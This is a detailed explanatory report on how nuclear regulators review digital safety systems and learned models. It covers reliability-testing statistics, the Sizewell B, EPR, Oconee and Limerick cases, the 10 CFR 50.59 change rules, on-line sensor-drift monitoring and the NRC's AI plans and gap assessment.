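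The second part is independent confidence-building. A team from outside the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different tools, and reviews the supplier's testing. At Sizewell B, outside analysts used a mathematical tool called MALPAS to compare the code with its specification. Engineers also compared the machine code in the memory chips with the source code, because a faulty compiler could have introduced errors that do not appear in the source. Separate dynamic tests fed simulated plant events to the equipment and checked its responses.

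A careful development process can still leave a bug in the product, and an independent check of the product tests only some of its behavior, so an applicant needed to do both well. Neither produced the probability of software failure that the plant's risk analysis needed.

The dispute at Sizewell B was largely about the protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act when called on. The owner, Nuclear Electric, first wanted a pfd of one in 10,000 for the computer system, but critics doubted that anyone could demonstrate this for so much code. The eventual safety case claimed only one in 1,000, which was sufficient because the plant also had a secondary protection system that used magnetic logic and no software.

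### How many tests would be enough?

A pfd is a probability, so in principle it can be measured. Suppose a protection system faces *n* independent test demands and passes them all. If its true pfd were *p*, the chance of that clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be confident at level *C* that the pfd is below *p*, a tester keeps going until a system as bad as *p* would have had no more than a 1 − *C* chance of getting that far:

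(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, which gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For 99% confidence and a pfd of one in 10,000, the numerator is −4.605 and the denominator is about −0.0001, so the tester needs 46,050 demands without a failure. The table gives other cases. Its last column assumes one rig runs a half-hour simulated event for each test.

| pfd to be shown | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Time on one rig at 99% |
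|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 96 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 2.6 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 26 years |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more tests, while each tenfold improvement in reliability requires ten times as many. Several rigs can share the tests, but Sizewell B's retreat from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 still mattered a great deal because, as the table shows, it cut the number of tests required by a factor of ten.

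If the program fails once and the tester carries on without fixing the fault, supporting the same claim of one failure in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence takes about 66,000 test demands in total. In practice nobody would leave a known fault in a protection system, and fixing it produces a different program, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero.

The formula takes no interest in how the program came to be, so it applies to a frozen neural network as well as to hand-written code. That is a real attraction. The difficulty lies in what it assumes about the tests, and there are four assumptions worth separating:

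- The test demands come from the same distribution as real demands, with each kind of event as frequent, and each reading as noisy, as it would be at the plant.
- The tests are independent of each other, so a program that remembers earlier inputs has to start each one from a properly reset or realistic state.
- The tester can tell a right answer from a wrong one every time.
- The program that passed is the program that the plant installs.

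The distribution of demands is already a problem for conventional software, because real demands on a protection system are rare and engineers have to estimate what they look like. A learned model makes the problem worse, because the test demands would probably come from the simulator that supplied its training accidents, or from a similar one. Suppose that 1% of real demands are of a kind the simulator never produces, and that the model misses half of those. Its true pfd is at least one in 200, fifty times the limit of one in 10,000, yet it can still pass all 46,050 tests.

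Tests of conventional software could have the same gap, but reviewers can also reason from the trip rule itself. For a neural network, reviewers depend almost entirely on the tests, so an error in the test distribution is more dangerous.

Machine learning developers often try many versions of a model on the same held-out examples and keep the best. Those examples are then no longer a fair sample for testing that model, because they were used to choose it. A valid statistical claim would need 46,050 fresh demands that played no part in the selection, and every retraining would require another batch.

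### The EPR: too many connections

In November 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators published a joint statement on the I&C of the EPR, a large pressurized-water reactor from the French company AREVA that each of them was reviewing. They wrote that the original design did not comply with the principle of independence, because the control and safety systems had a very high degree of complex interconnection.

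A fault in everyday control equipment might therefore reach the equipment meant to correct it. The plant owners and AREVA had to show that this would not happen, which was difficult with so many data links.

AREVA and the owners agreed to change the architecture. The British version gained a backup safety system that uses no computers, and the British regulators accepted the design in December 2012. The Finnish reactor, Olkiluoto 3, also has a hardwired backup. The three countries' solutions could differ as long as they provided a comparable level of safety.

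In *Other Industries' I&C Regulations*, an article taken from a December 2018 report to Congress, NRC (2019) staff wrote that regulators in different countries all want diversity and defense-in-depth against shared failures, but accept a variety of ways to demonstrate them. The staff also compared nuclear practice with aerospace, aviation, chemical plants and railways, and reported that in most cases those industries used diversity in comparable ways. This weakens the US industry's complaint that nuclear regulators are unusual in relying on diversity, though not its complaint about having to assume that shared failures will happen. The staff did see something to borrow from aviation, where the rigor of software development depends on how a failure would affect the aircraft.

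### Oconee: the first American conversion

Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina, with three pressurized-water reactors, was the first operating US plant to replace both its reactor trip and its emergency actuation equipment with a digital system. The NRC had reviewed the system's AREVA computer platform in general terms in 2000. Duke first applied in 2005, withdrew the application, and applied again in 2008. The NRC approved the change in January 2010, and Duke installed the equipment one unit at a time over the next few years.

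Much of the review concerned communication between channels. Oconee's computers share readings so that each channel can discard an outlying value. This helps the system cope with a bad sensor, but it could also let a fault in one channel spread to the others. Duke had to show that a corrupted or missing message could not stop the receiving channel from doing its job. It also provided separate equipment to start emergency cooling if a shared software failure disabled the main system.

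According to the transcript of a 2018 NRC briefing, an industry speaker said the Oconee system was "working magnificently" and credited its constant self-checking of signals. But a trip system seldom has to trip, so years of smooth running show that it rarely trips by mistake and provide very little evidence about its probability of failure on demand (pfd).

Other owners were reluctant to follow. *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024), a project report on the Idaho National Laboratory's website, attributes this to the regulatory and financial risk of going first under a newer review process, in which the NRC can approve a design before the owner has finished testing the system. Limerick's owner volunteered to go first.

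### Limerick: one system in place of several

Limerick, near Philadelphia, has two boiling-water reactors. In September 2022 its owner, Constellation, asked the NRC for permission to install one digital plant protection system from Westinghouse in place of the separate analog systems that trip the reactor, isolate its steam lines and start emergency cooling. Constellation (2026) puts the cost of the modernization project at $167 million and calls it the first large-scale digital safety upgrade at an operating US plant, a description that leaves out Oconee's earlier digital upgrade. The NRC (2026) more carefully describes Limerick as the first operating plant authorized to replace multiple analog safety systems with a single digital one.

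Putting everything in one system simplifies maintenance, but one shared defect could then disable the trip and the emergency cooling together, so a great deal depends on the backup. Schumacher's talk on the project, *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (2024), describes a diverse protection system that runs on the plant's ordinary control computers, which use a different platform from the main system.

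The dispute that nearly upset the schedule was about the component interface module, a small part that passes commands from the protection system to individual pumps and valves. The diverse backup system relied on the same modules. If a latent design defect disabled them all, the valves would not move even though both systems issued correct commands.

Constellation first argued that the module contained enough diversity within itself. By July 2025 it planned to drop that claim and rely on thorough testing alone. NRC staff were not satisfied, because the extra tests had covered the module's logic but not the logic and hardware together. NRC's *Options Available to Constellation to Address the Limerick Proposed Plant Protection System* (2025) lists nine options. For example, Constellation could finish the tests or accept a license condition requiring them before startup. It could redesign the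 module, or reroute the diverse system around it, as at Vogtle 3 and 4. It could also keep hardwired manual controls in the control room, or use the risk-based route that the NRC had opened in its 2024 guidance. The staff said some options might take too long for an installation in April 2026.

Constellation sent four more letters between July 30 and October 1, bringing the total to 30 supplements. The NRC issued the amendments on January 2, 2026, more than three years after the application. The new license condition in NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) requires tests of critical hardware against earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference before the first unit restarts with the new system. It includes no tests of the module's logic, so the staff evidently did not use it to settle the matter.

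In addition to the document review, NRC inspectors visited Westinghouse's site in Warrendale, Pennsylvania, during four separate weeks in 2025 to examine its quality work on the project. This is the American counterpart of checking excellence of production, except that the regulator's own staff did the checking.

Constellation has repeatedly delayed installation. It had planned to start work on Unit 1 in April 2024 and Unit 2 in April 2025. In its *Supplement to License Amendment Request to Revise the Licensing and Design Basis* (2024), the company blamed new design issues and manufacturing schedules, and moved the work to April 2026 for Unit 1 and April 2027 for Unit 2.

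Unit 1 had its refueling outage in spring 2026. Constellation (2026) afterward listed work that included cooling tower upgrades and generator parts, but did not mention a protection system. Constellation's March slides, *Limerick Request to Adopt Risk-Informed Completion Times for Digital PPS TS* (2026), refer to installation at Unit 2 in spring 2027. Probably Unit 2 will now go first and Unit 1, which refuels every two years, will wait until 2028. If so, America's flagship digital protection system is licensed but has not yet been used to protect a reactor.

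To simplify its application, Constellation also left the new system out of an arrangement that let Limerick use risk calculations to decide how long a failed instrument may stay out of service. The company is now asking for that permission back, with some exceptions, in its *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (2026). Four of the excluded functions are not in the plant's risk model, so the calculation cannot be done for them.

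### When can a US plant make the change without asking?

Plants have a strong incentive to avoid a three-year review. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 lets them change equipment without prior NRC approval if the change passes two tests.

A plant owner can make a change without a license amendment only if it requires no new technical specifications and the answer to each of eight questions is no. Four of the questions are whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two are whether it could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result that the safety analysis had not considered. The last two are whether it would alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactivity, or depart from the approved methods of calculation.

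The questions about malfunctions are the hard ones for software. Replacing analog channels with a program makes a shared software failure possible, and the plant's existing analysis may not cover the result of that failure. For years, owners could not be sure how unlikely such a failure had to be before they could answer no to these questions.

The NRC addressed this in Regulatory Issue Summary (RIS) 2002-22, which endorsed a 2001 industry report, and in a supplement of May 2018. The supplement lets engineers judge whether a failure is sufficiently unlikely by making a "qualitative assessment" of the design, the quality of the development process and the operating history. NEI's *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems* reports that the supplement took more than three years of effort and over 50 public meetings. But the NRC wrote that the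 supplement was not directed at replacements of the reactor protection system or the system that starts emergency cooling, since these would probably raise further considerations. The speaker who praised Oconee in 2018 credited the supplement with reducing the uncertainty for systems of low safety significance.

In November 2026 the NRC proposed to remove that restriction in draft revisions of both RIS 2002-22 and its supplement (docket NRC-2026-5248). According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the NRC says the old wording "gave a mistaken impression" that the guidance restricted such changes. The draft also points owners to current guidance, which makes sense because the 2001 industry report that RIS 2002-22 endorses was evaluated against a 1997 review plan. Newer advice includes the NRC's *RG 1.187*, which covers a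 2020 industry appendix on applying 10 CFR 50.59 to digital changes.

One argument for the draft is that 10 CFR 50.59 has never excluded protection systems, so guidance that seemed to exclude them was stricter than the rule. Another is that plants are more likely to replace aging analog parts if they can do so without a three-year review. The Nuclear Energy Institute had been pressing for such changes. NRC staff heard its recommendations in January 2026 and held a day-long workshop in February. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists among the topics shared failures under 10 CFR 50.59 and operating data that might show which failures are credible.

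Comments are due 30 days after publication on November 20, so the period is still open in early December. The most obvious objection comes from the Limerick record, where NRC staff found that the main system and its backup depended on the same module, and that its tests had not run the logic and hardware together. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner's own engineers would have made that judgment. The NRC would have seen a summary, perhaps up to two years later, and inspectors might not have picked that change to examine.

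The draft is also hard to reconcile with the staff's refusal in 2022 to accept that good design could make a shared software failure improbable, because a qualitative assessment relies on much the same kind of judgment by the owner's engineers. An owner can reply that "sufficiently unlikely" needs no exact figure, only a comparison with other failures that the safety analysis leaves out, such as calibration errors. That is a fair answer for a simple device that thousands of plants and factories have used for years, but a weaker one for a new program that has to work in an accident.

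The draft may have less practical effect than either side expects, because it does not change the eight questions or the rule on technical specifications. Limerick's amendments rewrote a large part of its technical specifications and dropped several periodic tests, so Constellation would have needed approval anyway. Much of the saving from digital equipment comes from dropping those tests. Owners can use 10 CFR 50.59 most easily if they replace one part of a protection system at a time and keep the same operating limits.

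Some newer reactors will be able to judge changes by their effect on risk instead of by the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC accepted an industry method for doing this in Regulatory Guide 1.261, issued in June 2026 (NRC, 2026). The method is for plants whose original license rests on a similar risk-based analysis, so most of today's fleet does not qualify.

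## Which learned models have regulators already reviewed or accepted?

Regulators' longest experience with learned models is in on-line monitoring, which is separate from the protection programs and helps determine when a plant's pressure, level and flow sensors need recalibration. A model built from the plant's past readings predicts what each sensor should show now. If a sensor's readings keep differing from the predictions, it has probably drifted.

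US plants have traditionally had to calibrate every redundant safety-related channel at each refueling outage. Technicians feed each instrument a series of known inputs and adjust it if the output is wrong. The first volume of NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006) reports that fewer than 5% of instruments need any correction. The unnecessary calibrations take labor and expose workers to radiation, and each one risks putting a good instrument out of adjustment. A sensor that drifts soon after an outage can also stay wrong until the next one.

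### Three ways to predict a reading

Three learned methods dominate the regulatory literature. Each takes the current readings of a group of related sensors and returns an estimate for every one of them, so engineers call the models autoassociative.

Kernel regression keeps a library of past readings from a period when the sensors were healthy. Given a new set of readings *x*, it measures the distance *d*ᵢ to each stored set *x*ᵢ and averages the stored sets, with the closest counting most:

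estimate = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ² / 2*h*²).

The engineer chooses *h*, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The multivariate state estimation technique (MSET), which Argonne National Laboratory developed, also uses a library. It looks for the combination of stored states that best matches the new readings, and it allows for the fact that many stored states resemble each other. If **D** is the matrix whose columns are the stored states, then

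estimate = **D**(**D**ᵀ ⊗ **D**)⁻¹(**D**ᵀ ⊗ *x*),

where ⊗ is a nonlinear measure of similarity. With ordinary multiplication in place of ⊗, this would be least-squares regression.

An autoassociative neural network learns to reproduce healthy sensor readings without keeping a library of them. It passes the readings through a middle layer with fewer units than there are sensors, then expands them again, and training adjusts its weights until the output matches healthy readings. When four pressure transmitters measure the same pressure, one number in the middle layer can be enough to reproduce all four readings, so the network has little capacity to reproduce an error in just one of them.

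The gap between a reading and its estimate is noisy, so MSET uses a sequential probability ratio test, which adds up evidence until it supports either "no drift" or "drift of a given size" strongly enough. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 psi and the test is set to detect a shift of 4 psi. Each gap *r* then adds (4/2²)(*r* − 4/2) = *r* − 2 to a running score. With error rates of 1%, the test signals drift when the score reaches ln 99, about 4.6, so three gaps of 4 psi in a row are enough. The calculation assumes that the noise is independent from one reading to the next, which slow swings in plant conditions can make false.

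### A sensor that drifts by 1 psi a month

Suppose four pressurizer pressure transmitters each cover 1,700 to 2,500 psig, and the true pressure is steady at 2,235 psig. Three read correctly. The fourth reads 1 psi higher each month, and the plant flags any gap of 8 psi, which is 1% of the range.

The model's estimate for the fourth sensor depends partly on that sensor's own reading. Suppose that reading has a weight of 25%, as in a plain average of four sensors. After a year the sensor reads 2,247 psi, the model predicts 2,238 psi, and the 9 psi gap raises a flag. Kernel regression with *h* = 5 and stored states every 5 psi from 2,225 to 2,245 also predicts about 2,238 psi.

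If the sensor's own reading instead has a weight of 90%, the prediction is 2,245.8 psi and the gap is only 1.2 psi. The prediction has moved with the drift, which hides it. Engineers call this auto-sensitivity. A neural network whose middle layer is too wide can easily have this problem, because it can score nearly perfectly on healthy data by copying its input to its output.

Retraining can also hide the drift. If the plant retrains the first model every six months on the latest readings, the model learns that the fourth sensor normally reads 6 psi above the others.

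| Months | Fourth sensor reads (psig) | Gap with 25% weight (psi) | Gap with 90% weight (psi) | Gap with 25% weight, just before each retraining (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,235 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2,241 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 2,247 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 18 | 2,253 | 13.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

If all four transmitters drift together, their readings still agree, so a model that uses only those readings can't detect the drift. A model that also uses other measurements might detect the drift. Water and steam in the pressurizer are at the boiling point, so a real pressure rise of 12 psi would raise the temperature by about 0.8°F. But a plant thermometer can easily be wrong by that much, so the drift would have to be larger for the model to detect it reliably.

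Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) describes a real drift in one of four steam generator level transmitters. The transmitter's reading was normally offset from the average of the four. As it failed, its reading moved toward that average, so comparing the two made it look healthier. Westinghouse's machine learning model had learned the normal relationship and flagged the change. Westinghouse chose this one case to demonstrate its own software. An average that corrects for each sensor's usual offset should catch the same drift, so the case supports learning the offsets, which does not take a complex model.

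### What the NRC accepted in 2000

In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) asked the NRC to accept on-line monitoring in principle for all plants. The NRC staff's safety evaluation of July 24, 2000 is the main regulatory precedent for learned models in nuclear I&C. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints the evaluation.

EPRI proposed that technicians calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group at every outage, plus any that the monitoring flagged. With four sensors in a group and two years between outages, a sensor that the monitoring never flagged could go eight years without calibration.

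The staff listed four weaknesses of on-line monitoring. It checks a sensor only at the plant's operating point, its reference value is an estimate, its accuracy does not trace back to national measurement standards, and it means technicians inspect the instruments less often. The first weakness matters because the trip limit is not at the operating point. If a pressurizer transmitter's output rises 1% too steeply, it reads about 5 psi high at normal pressure and 7 psi high at the 2,385 psig trip limit. That error is visible in normal operation. A similar fault produces no visible error in an instrument that normally reads at the bottom of its range. An auxiliary feedwater flow transmitter, for example, normally reads zero and would still read zero if it stopped working. The staff therefore excluded such instruments unless the plant could justify including them.

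EPRI's evidence came from about 6,700 calibrations at 18 plants. Transmitters were as likely to drift up as down, and redundant ones did not tend to drift together. An instrument that was accurate at one point in its range was usually accurate at others, so a plant could cover the remaining risk with an extra allowance. Engineers from the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina told the staff that they had monitored instruments this way for eight years.

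The staff agreed that monitoring was less accurate than calibration, but found that it gave more assurance over a whole operating cycle because it ran much more often. They accepted the concept and set 14 requirements for any plant that wanted to relax its calibration schedule. Several bear directly on a learned model:

- The plant must put a bound on the estimate's uncertainty and include it in the limits for action.
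- The algorithm must distinguish a real change in the plant from a drifting instrument, or procedures must make up for it.
- The monitoring equipment must be isolated from the safety channels it reads.
- Nuclear quality assurance rules apply to the software, and the plant must control any change to the algorithm.
- Before each scheduled use, the plant should run a full test with simulated signals of known accuracy.

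Under the limits for action, a small gap needs no response, a medium one puts the sensor on the list for the next outage, and a large one makes the channel inoperable immediately.

The staff did not review the algorithms. EPRI had described two, MSET and a program that averages redundant channels after discarding outliers, and the staff let each plant choose. They could do that because the monitoring software cannot trip the reactor or block a trip. Even if it misses a drifting sensor, operators still compare the channels every shift, and technicians still calibrate one sensor in the group at each outage.

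The test before each use would show only that the software handles the simulated signals correctly, so it would not reveal if a sensor had already drifted when the training data were collected.

### What the NRC's research volumes added

The NRC staff had not reviewed the algorithms, so they would have to understand a particular method once a plant applied to use it. The NRC therefore hired the University of Tennessee to write a guide for reviewers, which became the three volumes of NUREG/CR-6895.

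The first volume surveys the methods and matches the literature to the 14 requirements. The second examines neural networks, kernel regression and MSET. According to Hines (2009), in *On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Extension*, the university's team chose these methods because EPRI's projects had considered or used them or because vendors sold them. The third volume applies the methods to varied plant data to see what happens when their assumptions fail.

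The two most important of those assumptions are that the training data contain no errors and that they cover the plant's future operating range. Retraining on data from a drifted sensor violates the first. The second is easy to violate with kernel regression, because its predictions are weighted averages of stored values and cannot exceed the highest one. If the stored pressures stop at 2,245 psig and the real pressure rises to 2,260, the model predicts 2,245 at most, and four healthy sensors each read at least 15 psi above the prediction.

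In the second volume, Hines, Garvey and colleagues (2008) also cover the uncertainty of the estimates. For some models, engineers can calculate it from a formula. For others, they can draw many random samples from the training data, refit the model to each, and see how much its predictions vary. This second method misses any fault that runs through all of the training data, because every sample contains the same fault.

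The uncertainty can take up most of the allowed drift. Suppose the trip calculations allow 8 psi of drift, the estimate may be wrong by 3 psi either way, and the gap shows only three-quarters of the drift. A sensor that has drifted by 8 psi can then show a gap of anything from 3 to 9 psi, so the plant has to flag any sensor whose gap reaches 3 psi. A healthy sensor can also show a gap of 3 psi, so this limit leaves no margin against flagging healthy sensors. With a poor model, technicians would end up checking healthy instruments, which the plant had hoped to avoid.

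The NRC did not endorse any of the methods, and Hines warns readers against basing regulatory decisions on the overview alone.

### Which plants changed their licenses

No US plant appears to have obtained a license change based on the 2000 evaluation. In Britain, however, Sizewell B has used on-line monitoring for many fuel cycles, and its owner at the time, British Energy, aimed to extend it to nearly 2,500 transmitters, according to an EPRI report on the NRC's website.

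The delay in the United States probably had several causes. The first applicant would have had to defend an algorithm that the NRC had not reviewed and address every applicable requirement on the list of 14. The staff had also judged EPRI's proposed changes to the technical specifications incomplete, so there was no standard wording to copy. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the delay to poor contact between researchers and utilities, and to utilities' worries about interference from regulators.

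Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), a company that tests nuclear plant instruments, ended the deadlock with a simpler method that compares each transmitter with the average of its group. Its report, submitted in July 2020, covers only pressure, level and flow transmitters that work by sensing pressure. AMS told NRC auditors how the method dealt with the 14 requirements (AMS, 2021).

The NRC's review, in NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), gives results from Sizewell B, where technicians had kept up manual calibration alongside the monitoring:

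| Outcome | Share of calibrations |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and manual calibration agreed | 81.8% |
| Monitoring flagged a transmitter that needed no adjustment | 17.7% |
| Monitoring missed a transmitter that manual calibration found bad | 0.5% |

The 0.5% is a share of all calibrations, most of which involved transmitters that didn't need adjustment. AMS reports that about 10% of transmitters need adjustment in a typical cycle. If that held at Sizewell B, monitoring missed about one in twenty of the transmitters that needed adjustment. The staff accepted the result because manual calibration also introduces mistakes, and AMS argued that manual calibration would have introduced more mistakes than monitoring missed.

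The staff still worried that a whole group of transmitters might drift together, which an average cannot detect. AMS found no such case in its records. The plant must still calibrate at least one transmitter in each group within a fixed period, called a backstop. This period is shorter for groups that seem more likely to drift together. The staff attached five action items for applicants.

The NRC approved the AMS report in August 2021. Staff met Southern Nuclear in September 2022 to discuss a proposal for Vogtle 1 and 2 in Georgia, according to the NRC's meeting notice. AMS later announced that those units were the first approved to use the report. On a later, undated page, AMS counts six approved units and requests for 11 more. Florida Power & Light's *Fleet License Amendment Request 25-01* (2025) covers seven units at Turkey Point, St. Lucie, Point Beach and Seabrook. The company asked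 the NRC to decide within a year of accepting the application for review, which would be around the end of 2026.

The approved method involves almost no learning. The Florida request specifies simple averaging and a "parity space" average, which gives less weight to readings that disagree with the others. Neither needs a library of past states or a neural network, and engineers can calculate the uncertainty of an average from the uncertainty of the instruments. The NRC accepted the idea of a learned monitor in 2000, but the license changes have gone to plants that use averaging.

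### Power uprates and weld inspections

Data validation and reconciliation also uses computed estimates to correct plant measurements, but it relies on physical laws. Suppose meters show 100 units of water entering a pipe junction and 61 and 42 leaving through its two branches. Inflow and outflow must match to conserve mass, but the measured outflow is 3 units higher than the inflow. If the three meters are equally reliable, the smallest correction changes each reading by 1, giving 101 in and 60 and 41 out. This also reduces the uncertainty of each flow by about 18%.

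Plants can use this to produce more power. Many analyzed possible accidents at 102% of licensed power to allow for error in measuring the reactor's output. If better estimates cut that error to 0.5%, a plant could run at 101.5% within the same analysis. According to a vendor's slide in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026), the NRC approved such uprates in 2024. The approval is a precedent for relying on a calculation to raise a licensed limit, but not much of one for learned models, because reviewers can read and check the calculation's equations.

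Inspectors who look for cracks in welds by interpreting ultrasonic echoes must first pass a performance demonstration, a test on samples whose flaws they do not know. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* concludes that machine learning systems are close to being able to pass such tests for one type of reactor vessel inspection, but it does not report that any have passed. Software already helps people analyze data from a different kind of inspection, that of steam generator tubes.

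Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* describes tests for the NRC of two models that a vendor supplied in April and July 2025. The laboratory ran ultrasonic data from welds between different metals through both models, and a senior inspector compared each result with the known flaws. The first model missed some of the flaws. The second found them all but raised more false alarms.

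The detection rate alone is a poor measure, since a model that called every echo a flaw would detect every flaw. The test also needs enough flaws, because a model that detects 90% of them has a 35% chance of finding ten out of ten. A model would have to find 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that its detection rate is above 90%.

A blind test suits a neural network because the examiners don't need to know how it reaches its answers, just as they don't with a human inspector. But inspectors also have experience that the test does not measure, which probably helps them with a weld unlike the samples. A network trained on samples similar to those in the test might pass and then do badly in the plant. Elen says the laboratory's next steps include retraining on weld data to find out whether models need adapting to each site.

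### What carries over to modern networks

In September 2025, NRC data scientist Dennis (2025) wrote in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that the 2000 evaluation and NUREG/CR-6895 "inform the process and requirements for modern AI use cases". His working group was still considering what form any new guidance should take.

If a plant wanted to use a modern neural network to flag drifting transmitters, most of the earlier work would apply with little change. The plant would have to show that the training data were clean and covered the operating range, measure how far the network's estimate follows a drifting input, control retraining, and keep calibrating some sensors by hand. It would still have to do all of this with a newer architecture, even one that might predict more accurately.

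The precedents are weaker on whether the NRC would accept the network itself. The 2000 evaluation did not examine an algorithm, the Tennessee volumes did not endorse one, and the AMS approvals did not address the issue. An applicant with a network would be the first to have its model's uncertainty analysis tested in a US license review of this kind. The NRC is preparing for similar applications. It has run its own experiment on monitoring reactor pumps. According to Iyengar's slides, staff are also developing a possible framework for machine learning that monitors passive components, such as pipes, which would judge it on autonomy, reliability and explainability.

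The precedents apply least to models that do more than predict a reading. At the same May 2026 meeting, Jake Farber of Idaho National Laboratory described foundation models that combine sensor data with logs and written reports, and an AI assistant that ranks the possible causes of a fault. A plant can compare a drift monitor's error, in psi, with the drift that its trip calculations allow. There is no such allowance for a ranked list of causes, and technicians have no standard input signal for testing it.

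## Do the NRC's existing rules cover machine learning?

The NRC's regulations do not mention machine learning, so a plant that wants to use it has to meet requirements the agency wrote for people, equipment and ordinary software. Since 2023 the NRC has been checking whether those requirements are enough. It has concluded that they mostly are, but its staff have acknowledged that it is hard to tell what a complete application would contain.

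### The 2023 plan and its levels of autonomy

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261), published in May 2023, covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Its main purpose was to prepare staff to review applications that might arrive within a few years. Much of the later discussion has used its scale of "notional" levels of AI and autonomy. The scale has no legal force, because only laws, regulations, licenses and orders bind a plant. The illustrative examples in the last column below are not from the NRC.

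| Level | Who decides | Could it affect plant safety or control? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People or conventional equipment | Not applicable | A fixed-limit pressure trip |
| 1: Insight | A person, with help from the model | No | A search of maintenance records |
| 2: Collaboration | A person, who vets the model's recommendation and carries it out | Yes | Advice on which transient is under way |
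| 3: Operation | The model, under human oversight | Yes | A learned pressure controller that operators watch |
| 4: Fully autonomous | The model, with no human intervention | Yes | A learned reactor trip |

The NRC expects to review systems at higher levels more closely. The levels depend on more than autonomy. A program that sorts maintenance reports without human oversight would probably be level 1, because it is business automation that cannot affect the plant.

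The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automatic system follows rules that people set in advance, and the agency's example is the reactor protection system. An autonomous system learns from data when to act and what to do. Today's reactor trip is therefore at level 0, although it needs no human action.

Some plausible designs fall between those definitions. Suppose a neural network estimates pressurizer pressure from other instruments, and an ordinary bistable trips the reactor when the estimate reaches 2,385 psig. Engineers chose the limit and the action, so the system is not autonomous in the NRC's sense. But if the estimate is too low, the reactor might not trip when it should, and a reviewer who considered only the autonomy level could underrate that risk.

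In September 2025 the NRC published a second plan, this one about using AI in its own work. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by Scott Flanders, then the agency's chief AI officer, sets three goals: make staff more productive, prepare them to use AI, and build the data and computing systems they need. The work it covers includes using generative AI to help review applications for power uprates. The plan has no autonomy levels and no goal for reviewing AI at plants.

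The NRC wrote the 2025 document to meet White House requirements on how federal agencies use AI, according to the agency's strategy page. Flanders did not withdraw the 2023 plan, which runs until September 2027, but the agency's web pages now call the 2025 document "the NRC's AI Strategic Plan". Work on how to regulate AI in nuclear plants has continued under a separate project plan.

### How the gap assessment worked

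That project began in June 2023 with a review of all the NRC's rules. The agency gave the work to the Southwest Research Institute, a contractor in Texas, and published the result in October 2024.

The researchers started with the regulatory guides. A guide describes a method that NRC staff accept for meeting a regulation, though an applicant may propose a different one. Guides are often more detailed than the regulations behind them, so conflicts with AI are more likely to appear there. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the researchers considered whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide's wording was flexible enough to allow that, and whether the guide adequately helped reviewers evaluate the result. They then checked the regulations for conflicts.

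They examined more than 500 guides and found potential gaps in 71, about one in seven. They sorted the gaps into eight categories, five of which matter less for I&C or touch it indirectly:

- Special computations: reviewers lack enough guidance to judge a calculation that uses AI.
- Testing before startup: a safety system with AI in it would probably need extra tests, including tests of software malfunctions.
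- Control room habitability: guides on clean air and low radiation assume that people are present, but in a fully autonomous plant only the equipment might need protecting.
- Radiation safety: language models could draft reports and track requirements, while the guides imply that only certified professionals do some of this work.
- Training and human factors: if a model runs some equipment, it is unclear whether operators should still train on it, or whether they need a switch to take over.

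The regulations themselves produced few conflicts, because most of them specify what a plant must do but not who does it or how to calculate it. The two exceptions were the regulations on emergency core cooling and on the fracture toughness of metal (its resistance to cracking), which require physics-based models with particular features. A neural network that only fits data would not qualify, however accurate it was.

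The NRC's Matt Dennis, who leads work on the 2023 plan, said at an event in February 2025 that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). He added that it was more complicated to show that a model is explainable enough to meet them. The NRC now describes its framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas that may need clarification.

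Rules that leave the method open can hardly conflict with machine learning, so the lack of conflict shows only that an applicant may propose a learned model. It does not show what evidence would persuade a reviewer to accept one.

### Three gaps that matter for I&C

Conflicts arise most often because a guide assumes a person does the job. Suppose a guide describes operators comparing the four pressure channels every shift, and the regulation requires only that the channels be compared. An applicant could propose a model that compares them every second, but would lose the benefit of following a method that the staff already accept.

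Changing "operator" to "operator or system" throughout the guides would be a poor fix, because the person is sometimes there as a safeguard. NRC staff accepted on-line monitoring in 2000 partly because operators still compared the channels by eye. A plant that also used a model for that comparison would weaken the case for on-line monitoring.

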